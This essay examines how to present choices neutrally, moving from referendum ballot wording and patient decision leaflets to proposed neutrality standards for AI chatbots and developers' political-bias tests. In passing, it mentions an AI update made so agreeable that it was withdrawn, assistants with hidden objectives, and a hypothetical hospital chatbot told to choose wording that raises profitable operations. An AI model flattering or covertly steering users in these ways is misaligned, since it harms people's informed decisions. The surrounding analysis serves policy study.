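A ballot paper has to describe a choice in a sentence or two. In the United Kingdom, a law passed in 2000 requires the Electoral Commission, an independent body, to advise on whether a referendum question is intelligible. The Commission's guidelines say that a question should be clear, simple and unambiguous, and shouldn't mislead voters or encourage them to favour one answer over the other.

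The Commission's researchers check a question by showing it to members of the public, in interviews and small groups, and asking what they think it means. The Commission also consults campaigners, academics and plain-language experts. It then publishes its advice, which Parliament can reject.

For the 2014 independence referendum, the Scottish Government proposed the question "Do you agree that Scotland should be an independent country?" The Electoral Commission found that people understood it, but that "Do you agree" could steer them towards Yes. It recommended "Should Scotland be an independent country?", which became the question on the ballot.

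A year after that vote, the Commission considered a subtler case. The government's bill for a referendum on the European Union proposed a Yes or No question: "Should the United Kingdom remain a member of the European Union?" The Commission's research again showed that people understood the question, but some campaigners and members of the public saw it as biased because it mentioned only one of the two outcomes and Yes stood for the status quo. In September 2015 the Commission therefore recommended adding "or leave the European Union" and replacing Yes and No with a full statement of each outcome. The government accepted the change.

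The new question is more symmetrical, because each outcome appears in both the question and the answers. Complete symmetry was impossible, because either "remain" or "leave" had to come first in the question and each verb has its own associations. The Commission based its advice on what people understood and whether they thought the wording was fair. Interviews with small groups can reveal a confusing phrase or a suspicion of bias, but not whether the wording would change the result.

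In 2012, during the debate over Scottish independence, the Conservative peer Lord Ashcroft polled three separate groups of about a thousand people in Scotland, giving each group a different version of the independence question.

| Version | For independence | Against |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you agree" that Scotland should be independent? | 41% | 59% |
| "Do you agree or disagree"? | 39% | 61% |
| Should it become independent or "remain part of the United Kingdom"? | 33% | 67% |

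Adding "or disagree" made little difference. Naming the alternative lowered support by 8 points compared with the first version, with a margin of error of about 4. The versions are not strictly equivalent, but nearly everyone in Scotland must have known that the alternative to independence was staying in the United Kingdom, so the last version reminded people of the alternative more than it informed them. Ashcroft's party opposed independence, which is a reason for someone neutral to repeat the comparison.

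Wording probably matters less after a long campaign. In an American survey experiment published in 2015, Craig Burnett and Vladimir Kogan found that ballot language could change support for a measure, but that the effect largely disappeared when people also saw arguments and endorsements. In the United Kingdom's 2016 referendum, most voters must already have known before they saw the ballot paper that the country might leave the European Union.

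Even a small effect could decide a close vote, however. Leave won with 51.9 per cent, so a wording effect of 2 points would have been enough to reverse the result. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that small, the Commission would need to ask about 10,000 people each version of a question, which is feasible for a national referendum. But a difference between the versions would not show which one was neutral, and an official who picked one after seeing the results could be accused of choosing the winner.

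### Two leaflets that follow the same rules

That charge helps explain why officials prefer rules they can apply without knowing what people will choose. Under the decision-aid standards and the Electoral Commission's guidelines, reviewers compare how a text treats each option. The Zauderer test doesn't require this comparison, and a cigarette warning needn't mention any pleasure in smoking, but courts applying the test also examine the disclosure before its effects. Such rules are harder to manipulate than a target for what people choose, and both sides can accept them in advance.

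A symmetrical rule can still permit descriptions that lead to different preferences. Suppose that two hospitals follow every IPDAS rule on probabilities and print these figures for the knee patient:

| Patients in 100 with less pain | Operation | Exercises |
|---|---|---|
| First hospital, after six weeks | 20 | 40 |
| Second hospital, after one year | 70 | 55 |

Each leaflet uses one denominator and one time frame for both options, and each could also give the number of patients whose pain did not decrease. Patients might rate both leaflets as perfectly balanced and answer every question about them correctly, yet the first leaflet favors the exercises and the second favors the operation. The standards require the same time frame for every option but don't specify which one to use.

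Printing both rows would solve this problem, but there are also results after three months and five years, and for walking, sleep and the need for a second operation. Including them all would make the leaflet longer, and Vromans and colleagues considered 16 of their 21 breast cancer aids too long. Craswell's warning that one disclosure can obscure another applies to leaflets as well as contracts.

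Martin and colleagues recommend testing new features of decision aids in experiments to see whether they cause bias. The two hospitals could do this by giving each leaflet to a random half of their patients and asking which treatment they prefer. If preferences differed, the hospitals would need to justify their choice of time frame, for example with evidence about how far ahead patients want to look.

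## Candidate standards of neutral presentation for AI systems

A hospital can test a leaflet on patients before printing it, but a chatbot writes a new answer to almost every question, so its developer needs a rule that works for untested answers. Given the set D of true descriptions of some facts, a neutral standard picks out those that don't favour one option. There are six main candidates, and an invented example will help to compare them.

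People with a heart condition can have an operation, which 90 in 100 survive, or keep taking tablets. A developer gives three large groups of patients different answers. Each answer describes the risks of both treatments in the same terms.

| Wording | What patients read about the operation | Share who accept it, P(d) |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | 90 in 100 people survive | 70% |
| Mortality | 10 in 100 people die | 50% |
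| Both | 90 in 100 people survive and 10 die | 62% |

The survival wording has a presentation effect of 20 percentage points relative to the mortality wording. This figure doesn't show which answer, if any, is neutral.

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) explains why a neutral answer need not leave people's preferences unchanged. Suppose only 30 per cent of patients wanted an operation at first, because most believed that half of all patients die. To keep the share at 30 per cent, a model would have to hide the actual survival rate or argue people out of believing it. Stray also describes an experiment from early 2024 in which conversations with several models moved voting intentions towards Joe Biden by up to 2 points, although the researchers had not told the models to persuade anyone. He thinks this shift doesn't prove the models were biased, because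 people may have responded to good arguments. The shift would suggest bias if the models had left out important facts.

### Plain, literal wording

Under this rule, a description in D is neutral if it contains no metaphors, emotive words or value judgements. Richard Brandt's ban on evaluative language was an early version. A more recent version appears in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of two online encyclopedias, one of them written by AI. It turns Wikipedia's neutrality policy into eight conditions, which include using fact-focused, non-persuasive language and avoiding judgemental language. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, includes a similar instruction to prefer neutral terms to loaded ones.

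A developer can test for plain wording by asking people or other models to mark loaded words. In the encyclopedia audit, the researchers used language models as judges and chose them partly for their different political leanings. The definition came from Wikipedia and might have favoured Wikipedia's articles, so the researchers repeated the assessment of 100 pairs of articles without that definition.

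OpenAI checks for emotive language in a test of political bias that it published in October 2025. The company gave its models about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, and had another model grade the answers. According to *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, the test looks for answers that amplify a user's emotional political language, present political opinions as the model's own or cover a contested topic from one side. OpenAI never defines "bias", according to the same report.

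OpenAI found about 30 per cent less political bias in GPT-5 than in its earlier models. It also estimated that less than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed signs of such bias. But most people ask ChatGPT about other things, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. If 1 answer in 1,000 concerned politics, 0.01 per cent of all answers would be 10 per cent of the political ones.

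In the heart example, all three answers are plain and literal, so a writer following the rule can still choose between descriptions that are 20 points apart. The writer could replace "die" with "do not survive", but would have no good reason to call the new phrase more neutral. Some political disputes are about which literal term to use, such as "fetus" or "unborn child". The same difficulty arose in the crime metaphor studies, which used "problem" as a neutral baseline.

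The rule can also exclude words that readers need. If recovery from the operation involves weeks of severe pain, a patient may learn more from a frank description of a bad night than from "post-operative discomfort". Requiring plain wording is still an easy way to catch insults and slogans, and people on opposite sides can often agree on which words those are.

### Equal treatment of the options

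Let m(d, x) measure how fully a description d treats option x, such as the number of words or the vividness that readers report. A description treats options x and y symmetrically if

m(d, x) = m(d, y)

for every measure on an agreed list. Decision aid rules contain many requirements of this kind. Among AI developers, Anthropic has adopted the idea most explicitly. Fortune (2025) reports that the company trains Claude for "political even-handedness", which means treating competing viewpoints with equal depth and engagement.

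Anthropic's test uses pairs of prompts that request the same task from opposite sides, such as an essay in favour of each party's health policy. The company ran 1,350 pairs in November 2025 and had a Claude model judge whether the two answers in each pair were equally helpful. Even-handedness scores were 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4. The differences among the top four are too small to matter much, and newer models have since replaced all six.

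These scores describe texts rather than readers. A judge could find two essays equally thorough even if one of them persuaded twice as many people. The results may also hold only in the language of the test. *Clash of Languages* (2026) applies Anthropic's scoring rules to requests for and against various positions, and finds that models' neutrality shifts with the language of the prompt. One of its measures is

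gap = score(against) − score(for),

where the score is how far an answer refuses the request or hedges. A positive gap means that the model resists arguing against the position more than it resists arguing for it. The researchers wrote the judging model's instructions in English but asked it to assess each answer in the answer's own language, so some of the shift could come from the judge. Even so, the finding is a reason for developers to test every language they serve. Tech and Social Cohesion's *The AI changed my mind. Should it?* asks whether a model should give different answers about which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to, depending on the language of the question. A developer who tested only in English would never find out whether its model does so.

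OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, also bars them from steering users by emphasising some perspectives and omitting others, according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*. An answer about climate policy, for instance, should include both economic and environmental arguments. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says objectivity is a default that only explicit instructions from a user or developer can override. The company also promises never to deliberately compromise ChatGPT's objectivity through hidden instructions. It describes the Model Spec as partly a target that its models don't yet fully meet. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list several changes to the Model Spec in August 2026, none of them to the rule on objectivity.

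All three answers in the heart example treat the operation and the tablets symmetrically, because each gives the same kind of figure for both treatments. A developer could also require that an answer treat good and bad outcomes symmetrically, and then only the answer with both survival and death figures would pass. Even then, "90 survive and 10 die" might affect readers differently from "10 die and 90 survive".

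Equal treatment goes most clearly wrong when the evidence is unequal. The Fairness Doctrine of 1949, for example, required American radio and television stations to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* recounts the criticism that this kind of neutrality gives fringe opinions equal time and creates false equivalence. Many people also believe the doctrine led stations to avoid controversial subjects. A chatbot can do the same by refusing to answer, which is why Anthropic's test measures refusals as well as balance.

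The encyclopedia audit avoids false equivalence by requiring fair and proportional treatment of significant views. But a writer then has to know what should determine each view's share of the space. If 30 per cent of the public and 3 per cent of experts hold some view about vaccines, allocating space by public opinion would give that view ten times as much as allocating it by expert opinion.

### Several descriptions and the spread between them

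Instead of looking for one neutral description, a developer could choose a set S of accurate descriptions, show all of them to the user, and publish

spread = max P(d) − min P(d), for d in S.

The spread in the heart example is 20 points. A spread near zero would suggest that the choice of description makes little difference on average, while a large spread would be a reason for users and doctors not to rely on a preference formed from any single answer.

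No company or government seems to have adopted this whole standard. The decision aid rule that recommends both positive and negative frames covers part of it. For politics, Free Systems' *Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* suggests showing answers from different points of view side by side, but notes that users may find several answers frustrating and that somebody has to choose the points of view.

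A developer would measure the spread by randomly assigning people to the descriptions and recording what they prefer. With acceptance rates of 70 and 50 per cent, a margin of error of 5 points requires about 700 people per description. That is practical for common medical questions, where thousands of users need much the same answer, but impossible for every question people ask. A developer could use a language model to predict how people would respond, but would first have to check the predictions against real patients, because models respond to gain and loss wording differently from people.

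The heart figures contain more information than the 20-point gap suggests. Let a be the share of patients who would accept the operation after either wording. The share whose answer depends on the wording is then

(0.70 − a) + (0.50 − a) = 1.20 − 2a.

Since a must lie between 0.20 and 0.50, the wording could matter to anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent of patients. If the mortality wording never makes a patient more willing to have the operation, the figure is 20 per cent. Half of the patients would then accept under either wording, 30 per cent would refuse under either, and the remaining 20 per cent would have no settled preference. When patients read both figures, 62 per cent accept. If everyone with a settled preference keeps it, 12 of the 20 per cent without one choose the operation.

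This is useful to a surgeon, who could spend more time with patients who find the decision close. But the spread depends on which descriptions the developer tests, so a developer who wanted a small spread would test only similar ones. Publishing the results could also influence patients, since someone who reads that 70 per cent of people accept after seeing one wording may take this as a recommendation.

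An AI system that uses a set of descriptions also has to choose how to present them to the user. In the example, showing both figures produces 62 per cent acceptance, which is close to the midpoint of 60. Acceptance need not fall near the midpoint, however, and there is no special reason to consider the midpoint neutral.

### Approval from people on each side

In his 2025 essay, Stray proposes judging neutrality by asking the people who disagree. He defines a neutral answer to a controversial question as one that as many people as possible on each side would say fairly includes their perspective, with the same percentage approving on each side. He calls this maximum equal approval. Wikipedia's policy inspired the idea because it lets editors check fairness by asking whether the participants in a dispute agree that an article presents their views accurately. A related aim in Anthropic's constitution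 is that Claude should be able to argue for a position in terms its supporters would recognise and endorse.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, give a formal version. Let s₁(d) and s₂(d) be the average approval of an answer by two opposing groups. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer would please one group more without pleasing the other less. Among the answers on the frontier, the neutral one has the smallest gap,

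|s₁(d) − s₂(d)|.

The frontier matters because people can dislike an answer equally. Suppose the heart patients include some who were already inclined towards the operation and some who preferred tablets, and they give these invented ratings:

| Answer | Approval, inclined to operation | Approval, inclined to tablets | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival figure | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Mortality figure | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
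| Both figures | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| "Most people survive, but some die" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The vague answer has no gap, but it is not on the frontier because both groups prefer the answer with both figures, which the standard selects. The calculation does not use the share of patients who accept the operation.

Stray and colleagues tested their definition on 20 American controversies, including abortion, gun control and immigration. They adapted 200 prompts from Reddit posts, some neutral and some angry, and collected the normal answers of five models. They also had GPT-5.4 write answers that argued for one side, and "balanced" answers with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. Each of 7,434 Americans then stated their position on four issues and rated one answer per issue, without knowing which model had written it.

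| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude, normal | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, normal | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT, normal | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, normal | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama, normal | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Conservative case only | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Liberal case only | 0.47 | 0.75 |

The balanced answer came closest to maximum equal approval on 60 per cent of the issues, and no other type did so on more than 15 per cent. On every issue, at least one type of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides, which is encouraging evidence that people who disagree about a policy can accept the same description of the dispute. But the average reader of a balanced answer scored slightly below 0.75, which means agreeing with "I approve of this AI response"; 0.5 means neither agreeing nor disagreeing.

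The balanced answer may have succeeded partly because of its format. It was short and had a fixed structure, whereas the models' normal answers varied. One participant praised a balanced answer for being "short and to the point". Stray and colleagues could separate balance from brevity by asking all five models for balanced answers of different lengths.

Some issues are also more difficult than the averages suggest. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 per cent lower for the balanced answer than for one that argued their side. On moving police funding to social services, liberals' approval was 14 per cent lower. Some people object to any mention of the opposing case. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "there are not two sides of this coin".

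The standard needs both groups because people apparently don't notice, or don't mind, unfairness in their own favour. When participants rated fairness instead of approval, their scores for an answer that argued only for their side and for a balanced answer differed by no more than 2 per cent. A developer who surveyed only its own users, or only one party's voters, would therefore learn very little from asking whether its answers were fair.

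Free Systems describes research by its author, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer that found a different pattern. Democrats preferred left-wing answers to right-wing ones and Republicans the reverse, but both liked neutral answers the most. In Stray and colleagues' study, each side gave its highest ratings to answers that argued its own case. The conflict may be explained by how the studies grouped people, since the first used party and Stray and colleagues used people's position on each issue. A Republican voter who supports legal abortion would be on the liberal side of that issue in Stray and colleagues' study.

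Approval is also an imperfect standard, because two groups who both overestimate what an operation can do could approve an answer that omits a complication neither has heard of. Stray expects the standard to favour accuracy, because a side will object if an answer leaves out evidence for its case. That works only if people know the evidence exists, so the standard suits long-running political disputes better than new diagnoses. Many patients have no position yet, and there may be no sides to survey.

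Somebody must also decide which sides to include. Stray accepts that an answer about the shape of the Earth need not always satisfy people who think it is flat, and proposes including positions that many people hold or that affect many people. Tech and Social Cohesion also reports the risks that extremists could manipulate the ratings and that groups with better access to developers could have more say in the defaults.

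An answer that both sides approve of may still change many readers' preferences. Stray doesn't regard this as a failure, since he wants people to be able to change their minds after seeing the best arguments. He offers his standard as a test of whether a presentation is legitimate in disputes about values, where there may be no better test.

### Accurate expectations

David Sobel's defence of informed desires suggests a standard for decisions about one's own life. After reading a description d, each person i forecasts what an option will be like for her. Call the forecast fᵢ(d) and what she later reports eᵢ. The best descriptions are those that minimise

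average of |fᵢ(d) − eᵢ|.

No developer seems to have adopted this standard. The nearest official rules concern whether a model's statements are true. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, the director of the White House budget office told federal agencies to write two principles into their contracts for language models (Vought, 2025). One of them, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete. OpenAI's August 2026 update to the Model Spec similarly clarifies how a model should respond when a user's question rests on a false premise.

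True statements can still leave someone with a false expectation. Stray lists several ways this happens, including omitted facts, cherry-picked examples and misleading framing. A developer who measured patients' forecasts of their own recovery would catch these, because a patient who has read ten true stories about easy recoveries will probably predict an easy one for herself.

Of the six candidates, this standard gives the clearest reason to include vivid material. Suppose heart patients predict how breathless they will be a year after an operation, on a scale from 0 to 10. If patients who read only figures are wrong by an average of 2 points, and those who also read an account of a typical recovery are wrong by 1.5, the standard supports including the account in the answer.

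But the standard gives no basis for choosing between the three original answers. They contain the same figures and don't mention breathlessness, so patients' forecasts could easily be equally accurate after any of them, yet acceptance would still range from 50 to 70 per cent. Two people can foresee the same outcomes and weigh a 10 per cent risk of death differently, and no later experience could show which weight was correct.

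The measurements are also difficult to make. The 10 in 100 patients who die can't report the outcome, and those who refuse the operation never learn what it would have been like. The survival wording leads 70 per cent of patients to have the operation and the mortality wording 50 per cent, so a simple follow-up would compare forecasts from different kinds of people. Recruiting only patients who have already booked the operation, as in the test suggested for knee surgery, would avoid this mismatch. Reports made a year later may also be misleading, because people often adapt to a result they would once have dreaded.

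Another practical problem is that the developer will probably have replaced the model that wrote the answers by the time a one-year study ends. The results would still be useful if they showed that a certain kind of description, such as one of a typical day in the third week of recovery, helps patients in general.

### No neutral standard, only a ban on manipulation

The least demanding standard forbids only manipulative descriptions. A developer may present the facts in any other way, and nobody has to claim that the permitted descriptions are neutral.

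*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) offers definitions that could mark the boundary between rational persuasion and manipulation. An AI system persuades rationally when it influences people by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It manipulates them when it exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to make their decisions worse or less independent.

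El-Sayed and colleagues accept that good reasoning takes relevant feelings into account, so on their account a frightening description of a frightening illness may be rational persuasion. Rational persuasion can still cause harm. For example, sound evidence could persuade a cook to give a child a nutritious meal when the cook doesn't know that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

They also admit that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and also shames a client about his body. Even unmixed cases can be hard to classify, because psychologists disagree about what counts as a bias. On the information leakage account, patients who view the operation more favorably after reading "90 survive" are making a reasonable inference. But if they are only responding to a pleasant word, the same sentence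 exploits a bias.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique aims to distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

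Vought's other principle, "ideological neutrality", is closer to a ban on manipulation than to a neutral standard. Under it, developers should not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In Stray and colleagues' study, GPT's normal answers scored 12 points higher with liberals than with conservatives. A lean like that would not breach the principle by itself, because it doesn't show that anyone intended it.

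The memo sets no passing score. Agencies must obtain documents such as a usage policy and a description of the model, and give staff a way to report biased answers. Agencies may also ask for the results of a company's own bias tests, including tests with pairs of opposing prompts. If a company refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. The Department of Energy (2026) passed these requirements on to its own buyers in guidance issued in May. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

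In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) forbids content designed to manipulate the political views of a specific person or demographic group. A model may write a persuasive speech for a general audience, but not a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities. In one example, a 41-year-old father asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. The model should give him general arguments and relevant information without tailoring the persuasion to him, because otherwise anyone could pretend to be the person they wanted to manipulate. The rule limits who a message is aimed at more than how it is written, so it doesn't restrict how vivid a speech to the whole country can be.

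Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude may appeal to someone's emotions or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and it must not exploit psychological weaknesses. The constitution adds that if Claude would not be comfortable telling a person how it was influencing them, something has probably gone wrong.

A researcher could apply that rule of thumb in an experiment. In the heart example, half of the patients who read the survival wording would also read that the mortality wording leads fewer people to accept. If acceptance among them stayed near 70 per cent, the influence would persist after disclosure. If it fell to 62 per cent, that would mean some patients had accepted only because they didn't know about the other wording. Asking users whether they feel manipulated would be less informative, since most people in Sabour and colleagues' experiment found the assistants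 with hidden objectives helpful.

How a ban applies to the heart example depends on why the system chose its words. Suppose a hospital earns money from each operation and instructs its chatbot to use whichever wording gets more patients to agree. Of every 100 patients who ask, 20 more will have the operation than if the chatbot had stated the mortality rate, and about 2 of those 20 will die from it. Some of them might also have died on tablets, so this isn't a net figure, but it is serious enough to raise the question of significant harm. Still, a court might hesitate to call an accurate survival rate a manipulative technique. If another chatbot gave the same sentence only because it is the usual phrase, El-Sayed and colleagues' definition would be hard to apply, and Article 5 probably wouldn't apply.

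A ban therefore still allows most presentation effects, but it covers motive and method, which the other candidates mostly do not. An answer with both figures, equal space and no loaded words can still be part of a manipulative conversation if the system brings up the operation every time the patient mentions her grandchildren.

### Whether an impossible standard can be approximated

None of these candidate standards yields a single description that everyone must accept as neutral. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no such standard exists for politics, because people judge neutrality subjectively and bias enters through training data, algorithms and users' interactions with a model. They still want developers to approximate neutrality, and cite the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality can be a matter of degree.

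Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia, takes a similar position. He defines neutral writing as laying out all sides of a disputed question without asserting, implying or insinuating that one of them is correct. He thinks writing neutrally for every culture and historical period is probably impossible, but that a writer can meet a strict professional standard he calls "good enough" neutrality.

One could object that an answer can be approximately neutral only if there is a neutral answer for it to approximate. If Velleman is right that the facts don't single out one correct representation, it is unclear what that answer would be. In the heart example, 62 per cent is closer to 70 than to 50, but that doesn't show it is closer to the truth.

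Cartographers can rank maps for a purpose without having a perfect one. No flat map can show every area and every angle on the globe correctly, but some maps preserve areas, others preserve angles, and a map that shows Africa as smaller than Greenland is a bad guide to area. Developers can likewise say that an answer with both figures is better than one with only the survival figure, because it is more explicit and leaves less room for hidden selection. They can say this without claiming that 62 per cent is the correct rate of acceptance.

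A fixed rule, even one that isn't perfectly neutral, also limits how much the writer can sway readers, as it does for leaflets and ballot papers. If every answer must give both figures in a set order, and outsiders can check that the model follows the rule, nobody at the company can raise acceptance to 70 per cent or lower it to 50 by choosing the wording.

The candidate standards sometimes conflict, and the idea of approximation doesn't determine which should take priority. An account of a typical recovery could improve patients' forecasts but break a rule of plain wording and annoy those who prefer tablets. Accuracy seems more important in that case, because the patient has to live with the result. No later experience would settle a dispute about abortion, so approval from both sides is a more sensible aim there. A developer that applied one standard to every question would badly serve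 either the patient or the person asking about abortion.

### Letting users choose the style

A developer could avoid some of these choices by leaving them to the user. Free Systems argues for this in politics. Its author worries that models will quietly infer people's views and tailor answers to match, as when an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o so agreeable that the company withdrew it within days. He built a prototype that gives a neutral answer first and then offers answers from named political viewpoints, so anyone who picks one knows it is slanted. Vought's memo would allow this, because it permits partisan judgements that users request, and so would OpenAI's rule that explicit instructions can override objectivity.

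The same idea could apply to vividness. A heart patient might choose between figures, a diagram, a plain description of recovery and a patient's account, or ask for several in turn. This respects differences between people, since a nurse may want a table and someone who struggles with percentages may want a story. It would also be fairly safe if every version had to contain the same facts, so that choosing a style never meant losing information.

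Letting people choose a style works less well when they can't tell how it will affect them. A frightened patient may pick the reassuring version without knowing that it makes people like her more likely to accept treatment. Free Systems cites research in which users preferred chatbots that shared their political views, although these chatbots left them less informed. The labels on a menu of styles also affect the choice, since "The facts" and "A patient's story" would attract different people from "Statistics only" and "What it's really like".

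A company that offers a political menu must also decide who writes the viewpoints. Free Systems suggests that companies could work with political groups, open a marketplace for outsiders or base each viewpoint on a well-known politician's published texts. A marketplace would offer more variety, but the company would have to rank the entries, and users tend to pick whatever is near the top.

Most importantly, a menu needs a default. If 90% of heart patients never change the setting and respond like those in the example, changing the default from showing both figures to showing only the survival figure would raise acceptance by about 7 percentage points. The developer would still have to justify that default to patients who didn't know they had a choice.
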